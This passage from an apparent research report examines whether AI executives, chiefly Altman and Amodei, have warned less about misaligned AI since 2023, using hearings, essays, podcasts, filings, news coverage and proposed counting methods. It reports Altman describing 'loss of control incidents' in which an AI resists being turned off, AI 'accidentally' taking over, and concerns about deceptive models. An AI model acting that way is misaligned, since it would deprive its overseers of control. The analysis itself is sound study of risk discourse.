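Altman had one real opportunity to talk about loss of control. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said some people were worried about AI and asked about the singularity, the point at which AI would begin to improve itself so quickly that nobody could predict what follows. Altman said he was incredibly excited but also cautious, and that he felt small next to it. He expected tools "capable of things that we can't quite wrap our heads around", which would help create their own successors. He said people could make this wonderful but had to approach it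 with "humility and some caution".

A coder would probably count this answer in neither tally, because Altman named no harm. But it is more serious than a summary of the hearing might suggest. In 2023 he reassured the senators that GPT-4 was a tool under people's control, and two years later he told them that nobody fully understood where the technology would go.

He also volunteered two concerns in 2025. After a question about protecting children, he added that people had begun to rely on AI for life advice and emotional support, and that this needed careful watching. Later he told Senator Jerry Moran, a Republican, that privacy would become one of the most important issues with AI because people tell these systems so much about themselves. Both concerns count as talk of risk but not of misalignment, because neither involves AI that escapes control.

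On jobs, he sounded more worried than before. In 2023 he compared AI to all earlier technological revolutions. In 2025 he said the speed might be different this time, and that nobody knew how fast the change would be. He was answering Gary Peters, a Democratic senator, who recalled Altman telling him privately a year earlier that AI could affect upwards of 70% of jobs (the transcript has "limited", which may be a mishearing of "eliminated"). Altman didn't dispute the figure.

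A word count shows how much Altman's use of words about danger declined. The table counts words that contain each string of letters in his spoken testimony. It excludes the senators, the other witnesses and the written statements, but includes several of Altman's answers to Hawley that the 2023 transcript lists under Hawley's name.

| Letters in the word | Altman, May 2023 | Altman, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
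| "risk" | 7 | 0 |
| "harm" | 7 | 0 |
| "danger" | 5 | 1 |
| "licens" | 7 | 0 |
| "extinct", "existential" or "misalign" | 0 | 0 |

Both transcripts contain errors, so a check against the recordings might change a figure by one or two. The drop in the first four rows is too large for that to matter. But the last row is the closest to the subject of the claim, and its earlier figure was zero, so it could not show a drop.

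The words also have to be read in context. Three of the seven uses of "harm" in 2023 concern what ChatGPT should refuse to write, such as content that encourages self-harm. The only use of "dangerous" in 2025 describes the mistake of treating AI like social media. A coder who searched for "align" without checking the context would have been misled, because in 2023 Altman used the word to ask whose values AI systems should follow. That question would remain even if every system did exactly what its makers wanted.

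The comparison leaves out written testimony because a witness can prepare it with colleagues and lawyers. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which opens with the "tremendous possibilities" of safe and beneficial AI, is one such document. In 2025, Altman said that his written statement covered the basics and used his spoken remarks to tell his story instead. A coder who mixed written and spoken testimony would partly be measuring how closely his remarks followed his written statement.

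### What the two hearings can be compared on

Altman had the same job at both Senate hearings, and both lasted long enough for many senators to question him. But the committees had different purposes, as their titles showed, and the other witnesses were different. In 2023, Marcus pointed out that Altman hadn't answered a question about his worst fear. No similar critic testified in 2025, when the other witnesses all came from companies with an interest in building more AI. Without Marcus, Altman's 2023 testimony might have been much more like his 2025 testimony.

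Altman also had fewer chances to talk about catastrophe in 2025. In 2023, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Hawley each gave him a chance, and he responded with a grave answer, a disputed remark and a hint. In 2025, only Fetterman did, and Altman urged caution. He may well have become less willing to warn of catastrophe, but one answer from 2025 is not enough to establish that.

One senator, Amy Klobuchar, questioned Altman at both hearings. In 2023, she asked about false information on polling places and about payment for news. In 2025, she quoted a columnist who couldn't tell whether AI was leading people to heaven or hell, but then asked about regulation, factual errors and fake videos. Her questions were similar at the two hearings, and she didn't ask Altman at either one whether people might lose control of AI. Her part of the record contains no talk of misalignment in either year, so it would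 show little or no change.

The hearings provide much stronger evidence about policy. Altman's position in 2023 was detailed:

- A new agency would license AI work above a certain scale of capability, and could take the license away.
- Models would have to pass safety tests before release, and independent experts would check the results.
- The threshold could be an amount of computing power, though he preferred to define it by abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.
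- Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules.

He told Mazie Hirono, a Democratic senator, that licensing was meant for more powerful future systems and that current models didn't need it. Because he had justified licensing by what AI might become, his later opposition to it could mean that he feared future systems less, or that he had come to fear regulation more.

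Altman gave the second explanation himself in 2025. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and Altman said it would be disastrous. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, then asked whether the industry could regulate itself. Altman said it could not and that "some policy is good", but he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works.

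That fear wasn't entirely new either. In 2023, when Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said it risked slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also warned against burdening small companies. By 2025 the risk of slowing American industry had become his main argument.

Some of the difference also comes from how the senators framed their questions. Cruz asked about a process he had already described as heavy-handed, whereas Lindsey Graham, in 2023, had compared licensing AI to licensing a nuclear power plant. In 2025 Altman still agreed that stricter rules should apply to riskier uses, and he told John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, that outside testing was an important part of OpenAI's process. But Hickenlooper had asked about voluntary testing, and Altman no longer proposed making testing compulsory, as he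 had in 2023.

### Altman's essays of 2023 and 2025

Essays avoid a questioner's influence because the author decides what to discuss. It is reasonable to compare OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman signed in February 2023, with his own *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025. Both look ahead to AI that surpasses people and are mainly hopeful.

Each discusses misalignment. In the earlier essay, Altman warned that a misaligned superintelligence could cause "grievous harm", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology could do the same. He acknowledged that some people in the field considered such risks imaginary, but said OpenAI would act as if they were existential. He also called for new alignment techniques as models became more powerful. These passages are a small part of the essay, but they help explain its plan to release systems gradually and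 become more cautious as they improve.

Altman gave the warning about small misalignments early in the later essay. He returned to alignment near the end, where solving it was the first step of his plan and making superintelligence cheap and widely available was the second. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which is good at keeping people scrolling but works against what they want in the long run.

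Both essays discuss misaligned AI, but the danger described in the later one is much less frightening than the earlier essay's superintelligence that does grievous harm to the world.

Altman's policy position softened as well. In 2023 he wrote that it might become important for outsiders to review future systems before training began, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. In 2025 he wanted society to start discussing the broad limits within which people could use AI, but he did not propose slowing its development.

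The comparison is flawed because the 2023 essay appeared on OpenAI's website as a statement of the company's plans, while the 2025 essay appeared on Altman's personal blog. An executive may feel more obliged to list the worst outcomes in a statement of company policy than in a personal blog post.

OpenAI's November 2025 post against deploying superintelligence that nobody can align and control is a closer match in this respect. It shows no clear fall in gravity from the February 2023 essay, because it also describes the possible harm as catastrophic. Its condition for deployment is at least as strict as anything in the earlier essay. But the post doesn't carry Altman's name, so using it makes the publishers match better but means the author is no longer the same.

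The result for 2025 therefore depends on which document a researcher chooses. Altman's essay suggests that he had become calmer, but OpenAI's post five months later suggests that the company had not. The essay is better evidence about executives, but OpenAI had not stopped warning about misaligned AI.

### Amodei's testimony and his essay on benefits

Amodei testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman. He divided the risks of AI by how soon they might arrive. He said bias, misinformation and similar problems were already present. Within two or three years, AI might help people carry out large-scale attacks, particularly with biological weapons. In the longer term, more independent systems might become harder to control and, at the extreme, could threaten humanity.

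Amodei raised the long-term risk in his prepared testimony, and it counts in the strict tally at the gravest level. His warning about AI itself was clearer than any Altman gave in May. But Amodei spent most of his time on biological weapons, a misuse risk, because he thought that danger was both severe and close. Misaligned AI was therefore secondary even in his testimony from the peak year.

In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how AI might cure diseases, improve mental health, reduce poverty, strengthen democracy and change the meaning of work. The essay contains far less about danger than the testimony, and some readers took it as a sign that he had changed his mind.

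Amodei anticipated this at the start, writing that he still thought and talked a great deal about risks because they were the main obstacle to a very good future. He had said little about benefits partly because market forces would probably deliver many of them anyway, whereas people's choices could make a real difference to the risks. He also didn't want to sound like a salesman or a prophet, or to make serious ideas seem like science fiction.

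He had now decided to describe the benefits because he thought that most people underestimated them and that motivating people took hope as well as fear.

These reasons make the essay a poor measure of how worried he was. He announced that he would write about benefits, so he would naturally write less about harm. His explanation could be self-serving, since optimism also helps a company that needs investors. But the choice of subject explains most of the contrast with the testimony, whether or not he was sincere.

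The settings differ too much for this to be a true matched pair, because a witness at an oversight hearing is there to discuss what might go wrong and someone writing a hopeful essay is not. His policy proposals are hard to compare for the same reason. In 2023 Amodei asked Congress to require testing of powerful models, protect the AI supply chain and fund better ways to measure what models can do. In the essay he proposed that democracies work together to keep their lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that joined them. He could easily have supported all of these proposals at once.

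What the essay does show is that the change of emphasis Lovely noticed in late 2024 was deliberate.

### How much three pairs can establish

Even a well-matched pair of appearances can show a decline in warnings by chance. Suppose a hypothetical executive warns about misaligned AI in 30% of his appearances every year. If a researcher picks one appearance at random from each of two years, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the earlier one contains a warning and the later one doesn't. The chance of the opposite result is also 21%. In the remaining 58% of cases, either both appearances contain a warning or neither does.

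Among pairs that differ, falls and rises would then be equally common. Three such pairs would all show a fall one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is not especially rare. Five would do so one time in 32. These calculations assume that the pairs are independent and fairly chosen. But two of the three pairs here are about Altman, and the essays already had a reputation for optimism before anyone paired them with something darker.

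The pairs also can't be used to estimate how often executives talked about misaligned AI. They include none of the podcasts, television interviews and conference talks in which Altman and Amodei did most of their speaking, and nothing from Hassabis or Musk. Altman's change of position on licensing is clear without such an estimate, because he stated both positions and explained why he had moved. But an estimate is needed to show that he talked less about misalignment, and the Senate pair is weak evidence of that because he said so little about it in the earlier testimony.

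A fairer comparison would pair every hearing, signed essay and long interview with the same executive's next one of that kind, regardless of content. Amodei's 2023 testimony, for example, would be paired with his next appearance before lawmakers.

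## What systematic counts have measured

A limited search of research papers found no study that counts AI executives' own statements about misaligned AI over several years, though it may have missed one. Without such a count, the share of appearances in which Altman, Amodei, Hassabis or Musk gave a warning in 2023 is unknown, and so is the size of any later fall. Researchers have done related counts of what guests said about AI on one long-running podcast and of which AI risks companies mention in their documents.

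### Eight years of one podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The interviews share a host and usually last two to three hours, so they differ from one another much less than a Senate hearing differs from a conference talk.

Two models separately summarized each guest's remarks about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. A third model compared both summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. The models then extracted 1,943 conclusions from these summaries, along with the premises behind them, and labeled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. The table shows five of the 107 topics, and a conclusion can have up to three.

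| Topic | Conclusions | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 324 | 164 | 102 | 58 |
| Existential risk | 209 | 106 | 87 | 16 |
| Concentration of power | 138 | 101 | 25 | 12 |
| Jobs | 120 | 36 | 66 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 114 | 89 | 11 | 14 |

About half of the conclusions on alignment and on existential risk were pessimistic, but counting pessimistic conclusions is different from counting talk of misalignment. Among the pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 14 were about a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity, and seven were about powerful people using AI to control everyone else, which is misuse. One optimistic argument was that people could lose control of a misaligned superintelligence, but that alignment would prevent this. A coder looking for talk of misalignment might well count that argument as a mild warning.

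The data could also miss a short warning. The models recorded the conclusions of a guest's reasoning, and one human reviewer noticed that they had treated a point about inequality by the AI researcher Andrew Ng as a premise for another conclusion. If an executive mentioned rogue AI in passing while arguing for faster progress, the models might record only the optimistic conclusion.

In the appendix, which compares professions, industry leaders were more optimistic and less pessimistic than academics. With topic, gender and time held constant, the odds that an industry leader's conclusion was pessimistic rather than neutral were about 43% lower than an academic's. But industry leaders are a much broader group than the heads of AI laboratories, and the estimate combines all eight years, so the difference could have been the same in 2019 and 2025.

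Guests as a whole were more pessimistic after ChatGPT's release. The odds of a pessimistic conclusion rose by about 47%, so if 40% of conclusions had been pessimistic before, about 50% would be afterwards. This figure covers every guest and every topic. After correcting for having tested 23 topics, Koçak and colleagues found no statistically reliable change in any single one. The overall rise may simply reflect Fridman inviting more worried guests. It also doesn't rule out a later shift toward optimism, because the comparison treats everything after ChatGPT as one period. If pessimism jumped in 2023 and had half subsided by 2025, the average for that period would still be higher than before.

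Two doctoral students checked the models' work on thirty summaries. In November 2025, at least one of them had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and they found arguments that the models had missed. The team revised the system, and in June 2026 both students accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same summaries without reservation. They knew they were looking at a new version, which may have made them more generous. They also checked the chains against summaries that the models had written, and they did not check the labels for topic and attitude, which a count of warnings would depend on.

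### The rise of "AI risk" in company documents

Company documents are easier to count than speeches because the law requires many of them every year. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings by public companies in the United States. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

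The trend was almost the same among British companies. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by companies listed in the United Kingdom. The share of reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, with the steepest rise in 2024, from 9.8% to 30.4%.

Hardly any of this disclosure concerns misaligned AI, so its sharp growth doesn't show that executives became more outspoken about that danger in the years when they are supposed to have gone quiet. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences about AI risk from the filings of 50 companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The average filing had 11 sentences about legal risks, such as new regulations and lawsuits, eight about competition, and five about harm to society, most often from hackers and fraudsters or from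 breaches of privacy. The researchers found no disclosures about AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

Jaworski and Sutton sorted risks into ten categories, none of which is misalignment. The most common in 2025 were competition, cybersecurity and operational or technical problems. To check for missing categories, they had a model generate its own labels for 100 passages. It produced 107 different labels, all of which fitted into the original ten categories. A passage about misaligned AI would probably have gone under technical problems, but if there had been many such passages, the model should have produced a label for them.

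Much of what companies wrote also lacked substance. Jaworski and Sutton classed a disclosure as substantive only if it explained how the harm could happen and what the company was doing about it. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met that standard. Many of the others made statements that could have appeared in any company's report, such as that AI is changing quickly and may affect the business.

### Two companies out of a hundred

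One study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), did count misalignment separately. It covered the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. Saeri, Graham and colleagues collected annual reports, AI policies and similar public documents, mostly in early 2026, and recorded which of the 24 risks in *The AI Risk Repository* each company acknowledged. A company only had to recognize that a risk existed or was relevant, so the test was easy to pass.

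Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one risk from AI, but only two acknowledged misalignment. A count of companies that mentioned any AI risk would therefore be 34 times as high as a count of those that mentioned misalignment. Both companies that mentioned misalignment were among the 13 in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, and 11 of those 13 acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people. Among the largest 1,000 companies, an estimated 0.2% acknowledged misalignment, though sampling uncertainty means the share could be as high as 2.9%.

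This result has two serious limits as evidence about executives. Saeri and colleagues chose companies by stock market value, so the study leaves out Altman's OpenAI and Amodei's Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the sample was drawn in December 2025. It does include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Tesla, which Musk runs. Because the documents were collected only once, the study also can't show whether companies acknowledged misalignment more or less often than in 2023.

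### Why a filing is not a speech

In the United States, a public company's annual filing must describe the most significant risks to its business or its securities. If the description is false or incomplete, the company may face a lawsuit or a penalty from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. An executive on a podcast is under no such requirement and can talk about whatever seems important to them.

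The legal duty can increase disclosure without anyone becoming more worried. The commission repeatedly warned companies against making misleading claims about AI, and shareholders sued some companies for allegedly saying too little about its risks. A cautious lawyer would respond by adding a paragraph on AI. Similarly, companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the commission issued guidance on it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

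The same duty can also lead a company to leave a grave danger out of its filing. Human extinction would harm shareholders, but it isn't a risk specific to one company, and the rules don't require companies to disclose harm to everybody else. Fear of liability may also discourage a company from admitting that its own systems could fail. The large technology companies tended to blame other people for the harm that AI might do. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use the technology. A search for "control" would find that sentence, although it is about customers rather than AI escaping human control.

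Documents a company publishes voluntarily are closer to executive speech, and one study covers OpenAI's. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks keywords in 424 of the company's web articles and 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025. Terms for safety and risk became much more common in the web articles after 2022, peaking in 2024, and spiked in the publications in 2019 and 2023. So OpenAI kept writing about safety after Altman began to sound calmer.

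According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, OpenAI's web articles fold reliability, security, governance and public engagement into a single idea of "AI safety". Articles about protecting a chatbot from hackers and about an unstoppable superintelligence would both raise the count. The 2024 peak is good evidence that OpenAI kept using safety vocabulary, but it could have done so while writing less about misaligned AI.

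### Existing archives as raw material

Garrison Lovely's compilation and the evidence sheets behind the AI Safety Index are a starting point for counting executives' statements. They contain dozens of quotations, most of them easy to trace, and would be useful for checking whether a longer list had missed a known warning. But because they are collections of striking quotations, they can't be used to calculate how often executives made such statements.

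Complete transcripts are better because they include everything an executive said, alarming or not. They exist for Altman's two Senate hearings and for his conversation with Tyler Cowen. Fridman's podcast has official transcripts for only some episodes, but Koçak and colleagues have published code that downloads those transcripts and the audio of the remaining episodes. A researcher could use it to gather the executives' episodes, put Fridman's questions back in and label the talk about misalignment. Altman was a guest in March 2023 and again in March 2024, and those two interviews are more closely matched than his two Senate hearings. But a single podcast has only a handful of appearances by each executive.

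Coders should listen to the recording of any passage they count, because transcripts can be wrong. The software that Koçak and colleagues used to transcribe episodes without an official transcript is 98% accurate, according to its maker. If that means 2% of words are wrong, a conversation of 20,000 words contains 400 errors, and one missing "not" can turn a denial into a warning. Even a careful transcript can assign words to the wrong person, as happened with some of Altman's answers to Senator Hawley.

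Web pages have a different weakness because their owners can change or delete them. Humanloop's account of Altman's views on regulation is an example. The US government keeps US company filings in a public database called Edgar, so anybody can see what a company disclosed in a given year and be sure of having the full set. There seems to be no equivalent for interviews and speeches.

### A count that would answer the question

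A researcher would first choose whose statements to count, and Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk are the obvious group. The count should begin several years before ChatGPT and include what each man said in earlier jobs, with the job recorded so that readers can leave those statements out. The researcher could add Zuckerberg and Huang for comparison, but should keep their results separate.

The next step is to list every appearance by these people and fix the list before anyone reads a transcript. This matters more than any other part of the design, since a researcher who adds items later will tend to add the memorable ones. No list will be perfect, but two people who search separately can estimate how much they have missed:

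estimated total = (found by first person × found by second person) / found by both

Suppose one person finds 80 appearances, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48, or 100. Together they have found 92, so about eight are missing. The true total is probably higher, because both people will easily find a famous interview and both may overlook a talk at a small conference.

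Some appearances will have left no recording, but they should stay on the list because they limit how precise the answer can be. If an executive made 50 appearances in a year, recordings of 40 survive, and 10 of those contain a warning, his rate was between 20% (10 of 50, if he gave no warning in the other 10 appearances) and 40% (20 of 50, if he gave one in each). A later rate of 15% would be a fall whatever he said in the unrecorded appearances, while a later rate of 25% might not be.

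Language models could do part of the reading. Jaworski and Sutton tested their classifier against passages labeled by a person. It found 97% of the mentions of AI risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged were correct. It was much worse at identifying which of ten kinds of risk a passage described. The number of labels that both the model and the person assigned, divided by the number that either assigned, averaged only 0.33. Jaworski and Sutton think part of the gap arose because the model added reasonable labels that the person had left out. Even so, it would be sensible to have a model find every passage that might be relevant and have people decide whether each one is about misaligned AI. Conversation is less orderly than an annual report, so the 97% figure would need to be tested again on interviews.

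Two people would then separately apply the coding rule to each passage, with names and dates removed. They need to see the question before each passage to tell prompted warnings from unprompted ones. Koçak and colleagues removed the host's words, which suited their study of guests' reasoning but makes this distinction impossible.

The results should be reported by speaker, year and type of appearance, though there may not be enough appearances for every comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% by the usual statistical standard, a researcher needs roughly 80 appearances in each period. Detecting a fall from 40% to 10% takes only about 30. A busy executive might give 80 interviews and speeches in two years, so a researcher could combine 2024 and 2025 and compare them with 2023. That may be the only comparison available for Amodei, who made so few public statements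 in earlier years.

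## How news selection and interview formats shape the record

Without a count of how often executives mention misaligned AI, most people rely on news reports and the interviews they happen to hear to judge whether executives now discuss it less. Both can change even when an executive's views don't, because journalists report only part of what executives say, and what executives say depends partly on what people ask them.

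### When warnings stop being news

As an invented example, suppose an executive makes 100 appearances in each of two years and warns about misaligned AI in 30 of them each year. In the first year, editors are keen on warnings, so the press reports 60% of the appearances that include one and 20% of the others. That makes 18 appearances with a warning and 14 without, so warnings feature in 18 of the 32 reported appearances, or 56%. By the later year, editors have lost interest, and the press reports 20% of his appearances whether or not they include a warning. It covers 6 with a warning and 14 without, so the share falls to 6 out of 20, or 30%.

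Someone who followed him only through the news would think he warned about half as often as before. The number of warnings in the news fell even more steeply, from 18 to 6. But he actually warned in 30% of his appearances, so the later news record is accurate, and the press had exaggerated how often he warned in the first year.

The size of the distortion depends on a ratio:

reported odds of a warning = true odds × (chance that the press reports an appearance with a warning / chance that it reports one without)

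Suppose 30 of an executive's 100 appearances included a warning. If the press was three times as likely to report those appearances in the first year, the ratio in the coverage would be 90 to 70, so 56% of the reported appearances would include a warning. That share would be the same if newspapers had halved their coverage of everything he said. A growing preference for warnings would therefore distort the share, but a boom in AI news alone would not.

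### How the press covered AI risk

Journalists' interest in the risk of losing control of AI was changing long before ChatGPT. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied *New York Times* coverage from 1986 to 2016. They paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs by the hopes and fears they expressed. The share of the newspaper's AI articles that voiced a fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. But the workers found only 231 mentions of this fear in the whole period, and a mention counted even if only one worker labeled it.

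ChatGPT's release brought a much faster change. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before the release with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 popular, free news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share of articles with language about danger, which included crime and deception as well as risk, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In sentences about AI, warning language became about three times as common relative to everything else.

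Two annotators also read 200 sentences from each period about danger. The share about a broad or unspecified threat from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. But the annotators also found more sentences about particular abuses, such as fraud, which have nothing to do with misaligned AI.

These results fit the first year of the invented example, in which editors are keen on warnings. They would also fit if editors' habits hadn't changed and experts and executives were simply giving more warnings. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know what people said that never reached the news, which a collection of published articles doesn't include. The study also ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it can't show what happened after the excitement passed.

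*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. It used a language model to identify the harms mentioned in English-language news articles from 27 countries. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, a category that included misalignment and loss of control. About half mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception. Existential risk appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles and 9.0% of the European ones.

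Even in a period that included the spring of 2023, most news about harm from AI was about something other than existential risk. If an executive talked about both jobs and extinction, a newspaper might well have reported only the comments about jobs. Existential risk also appeared more often in articles from right-leaning sources (9.1%) than in those from left-leaning ones (6.8%), so a researcher who changed the mix of newspapers between years could create a trend by accident.

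However, Allaham and colleagues combined all the months into one figure, so their study doesn't show whether the share fell after 2023. They also left out paywalled articles, and the model's labels for the kind of risk an article described sometimes differed from human readers' labels.

Opinion pages give a similar picture. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), three academics read 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. Long-term risk, including threats to humanity's existence, was part of the main argument in 11 pieces, and more immediate risk was in 31. Both became more common after ChatGPT, but most of the increase was in immediate risk. People from industry wrote 15 of the pieces, only one of which was about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the pieces on long-term risk, so in a sample this small, one person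 stopping writing could look like a national change in opinion.

None of these studies extends into 2025. Grunewald's search data suggest that the public had lost interest in existential risk by December 2023. Editors may have lost interest too, but the data don't show that. The invented example still assumes that warnings are no longer news in its later year.

### One talk and its headlines

A full transcript of a single event can show selection more directly. On 22 July 2025, Altman spoke at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington about the rules for large banks. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, interviewed him and then took questions from the audience. One audience member, Rob Blackwell of the financial company IntraFi, said that decades of science fiction had told people AI would eventually kill them all, and asked what kept Altman up at night.

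According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman described three "scary categories". The first is a form of misuse, in which a hostile group obtains superintelligence before anyone else can defend against it and uses it to design a bioweapon or bring down the power grid. He said his company kept warning about this and the world was not taking it seriously.

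He called the second category "loss of control incidents" and compared it to a science fiction film in which the AI doesn't want anyone to turn it off. It worried him less than the first, but he said it would be "a very grave concern if it came to pass". He said that OpenAI and other companies were doing a lot of alignment work to prevent it, but that it was still a real concern with such powerful systems.

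In the third category, AI systems "accidentally take over the world" without rebelling. People come to rely on systems much smarter than themselves, which they can't understand. Altman wondered what would happen if he handed OpenAI over to such a system, and imagined a future president who could do no better than follow ChatGPT's advice. Each decision might be right, but society would have given up much of its power to decide. He also described young people who already felt they couldn't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything.

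The second category counts in the strict tally as a prompted warning. It is clearer than anything Altman said about misaligned AI at either of his Senate hearings, including the one in 2023. The third is harder to classify because people lose control even though no AI does anything its makers didn't intend. A coder should record it separately.

The headlines were mostly about other parts of the talk:

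- Associated Press' *OpenAI's Sam Altman warns of AI voice fraud crisis in banking* (2025) concerned criminals who imitate a customer's voice.
- At Fortune, Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, led with the falling cost of AI. The next day he wrote about fraud in *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*.
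- Another report, which survives as News Sniffer's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear*, was about employment.
- Gross (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential*, came closest, with a headline that ended "both for good and ill".

The event page for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Fireside Chat* (2025) similarly describes a discussion about the effects of AI on banks, businesses and consumers.

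Reporters had good reasons for these choices. The audience worked in finance, and Altman had spoken vividly about fraud, saying it terrified him that some banks still accepted a voice as proof of identity. The articles could also cover more than their headlines did. But anyone who listed his warnings from headlines would probably have recorded this appearance as about fraud or jobs.

At least one commentary did lead with the three categories. A repost of it, Lifeboat's *Sam Altman’s worst-case AI scenario may already be here*, focuses on the third. According to the repost, Altman insisted that people were working to prevent the first two, but in the transcript he gives that assurance only about the second. About the first, he said he didn't know what else his company could do. Coverage that focuses on the gravest part of a talk can still make the speaker sound more reassuring than he was.

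### What the interviewer asks

The press would have had no such answer to report if Blackwell had asked about interest rates. A formula shows how much an executive's rate of warnings can depend on questions like his:

total rate = (share of appearances where somebody asks × rate when asked) + (share where nobody asks × unprompted rate)

Suppose an executive warns about the danger in 70% of the appearances where somebody asks about it and in 10% of those where nobody does (these figures are invented too). If interviewers ask in 80% of his appearances, he warns in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58% of them. If they later ask in only 30%, he warns in 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28%. His overall rate falls by about half, even though his likelihood of warning in each situation hasn't changed.

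The same fall could occur if the executive warned less often when asked. If interviewers still asked in 80% of his appearances but he warned in only 32.5% of those, his total rate would again be 28%.

The two distortions can also combine. If the press treated this executive as it did the one in the first example, warnings would feature in 81% of his reported appearances in the first year and 28% in the later one. The share would fall by nearly two thirds even though his beliefs and his willingness to answer had not changed. The distortions would probably occur together, because interviewers read the news when they prepare their questions.

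The Federal Reserve conference provides some evidence that questions affect which dangers an executive discusses, because Altman answered several questions about danger within about an hour, before one audience. Bowman asked how to think about risks while discussing data security, and he talked about factual errors and attacks that trick a model into revealing private information. When she asked about fraud, he talked about fraud. Stephen Scott, an audience member, asked whether AI would evolve its own morality. Altman said that he was "very much in the tool camp" and that people too easily see AI as a creature. A few minutes later, Blackwell mentioned AI killing everyone, and Altman described a system that refuses to let people turn it off.

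If the conference had ended after Scott's question, Altman's main remark about the nature of AI would have been a reassurance. A coder would have found no warning about misaligned AI and might have cited the reassurance as evidence that Altman no longer took the danger seriously.

### Altman with two other hosts

The day after the conference, the comedian Theo Von released an interview with Altman on his podcast *This Past Weekend*. It ran 95 minutes, far longer than a typical news interview. Harvey (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* that it "felt more like therapy than tech talk" and promised readers questions that nobody else asks Altman.

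Von asked Altman about the dangers of AI, beginning with whether its development should slow down, according to *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Altman described a race in which somebody else would move ahead if OpenAI did not. Von also worried that people would lose their sense of purpose, and Altman replied that humans would find a way to feel like "the main characters" of their own story.

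Von later asked Altman what he feared about AI. Altman talked about its effect on people's mental health and about a time when a new model did something he could not. Metacast's episode summary, *#599* (2025), lists mental health and privacy among his fears. Von also brought up the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's concern about AI that deceives people, and Altman agreed that there were real risks without naming them. Lichtenberg slightly overstates in reporting that neither man addressed warnings that AI could endanger human life.

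Altman probably hadn't changed his mind about loss of control between the conference and his conversation with Von, since the public heard both within two days. His answers may have differed because Von asked an open question about fears, while Blackwell named the danger he had in mind. Or Altman may have preferred to discuss rogue AI with bankers rather than with a comedian's much broader audience. Two conversations aren't enough to tell which explanation matters more, but they do show that his answer in one conversation doesn't reliably predict his answer in another.

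Business interviews offer a third comparison. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* is a long conversation with Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter about technology companies. It took place in March 2025, a few months before the other two. Thompson said at the start that he cared about business and wanted to know whether OpenAI was a consumer technology company. He asked about advertising, competition from DeepSeek and chip purchases, and Altman answered at length.

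Safety came up when Thompson suggested that OpenAI's old worries about releasing its models now seemed "quaint". Altman said "I still think there can be big risks in the future", but added that OpenAI had been too conservative in the past. Thompson also brought up companies that instruct their models to keep secrets, and asked whether teaching AI to lie wasn't a big problem if people worry about alignment. Altman told a story about an embarrassing instruction that xAI had given its model, and said the model was only trying to follow it.

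Altman said he still favored safety tests for the most advanced models but no longer expected governments to require them. He found that "a little bit scary" but thought it would probably be fine because "not that many people want to destroy the world", which suggests he was thinking about misuse.

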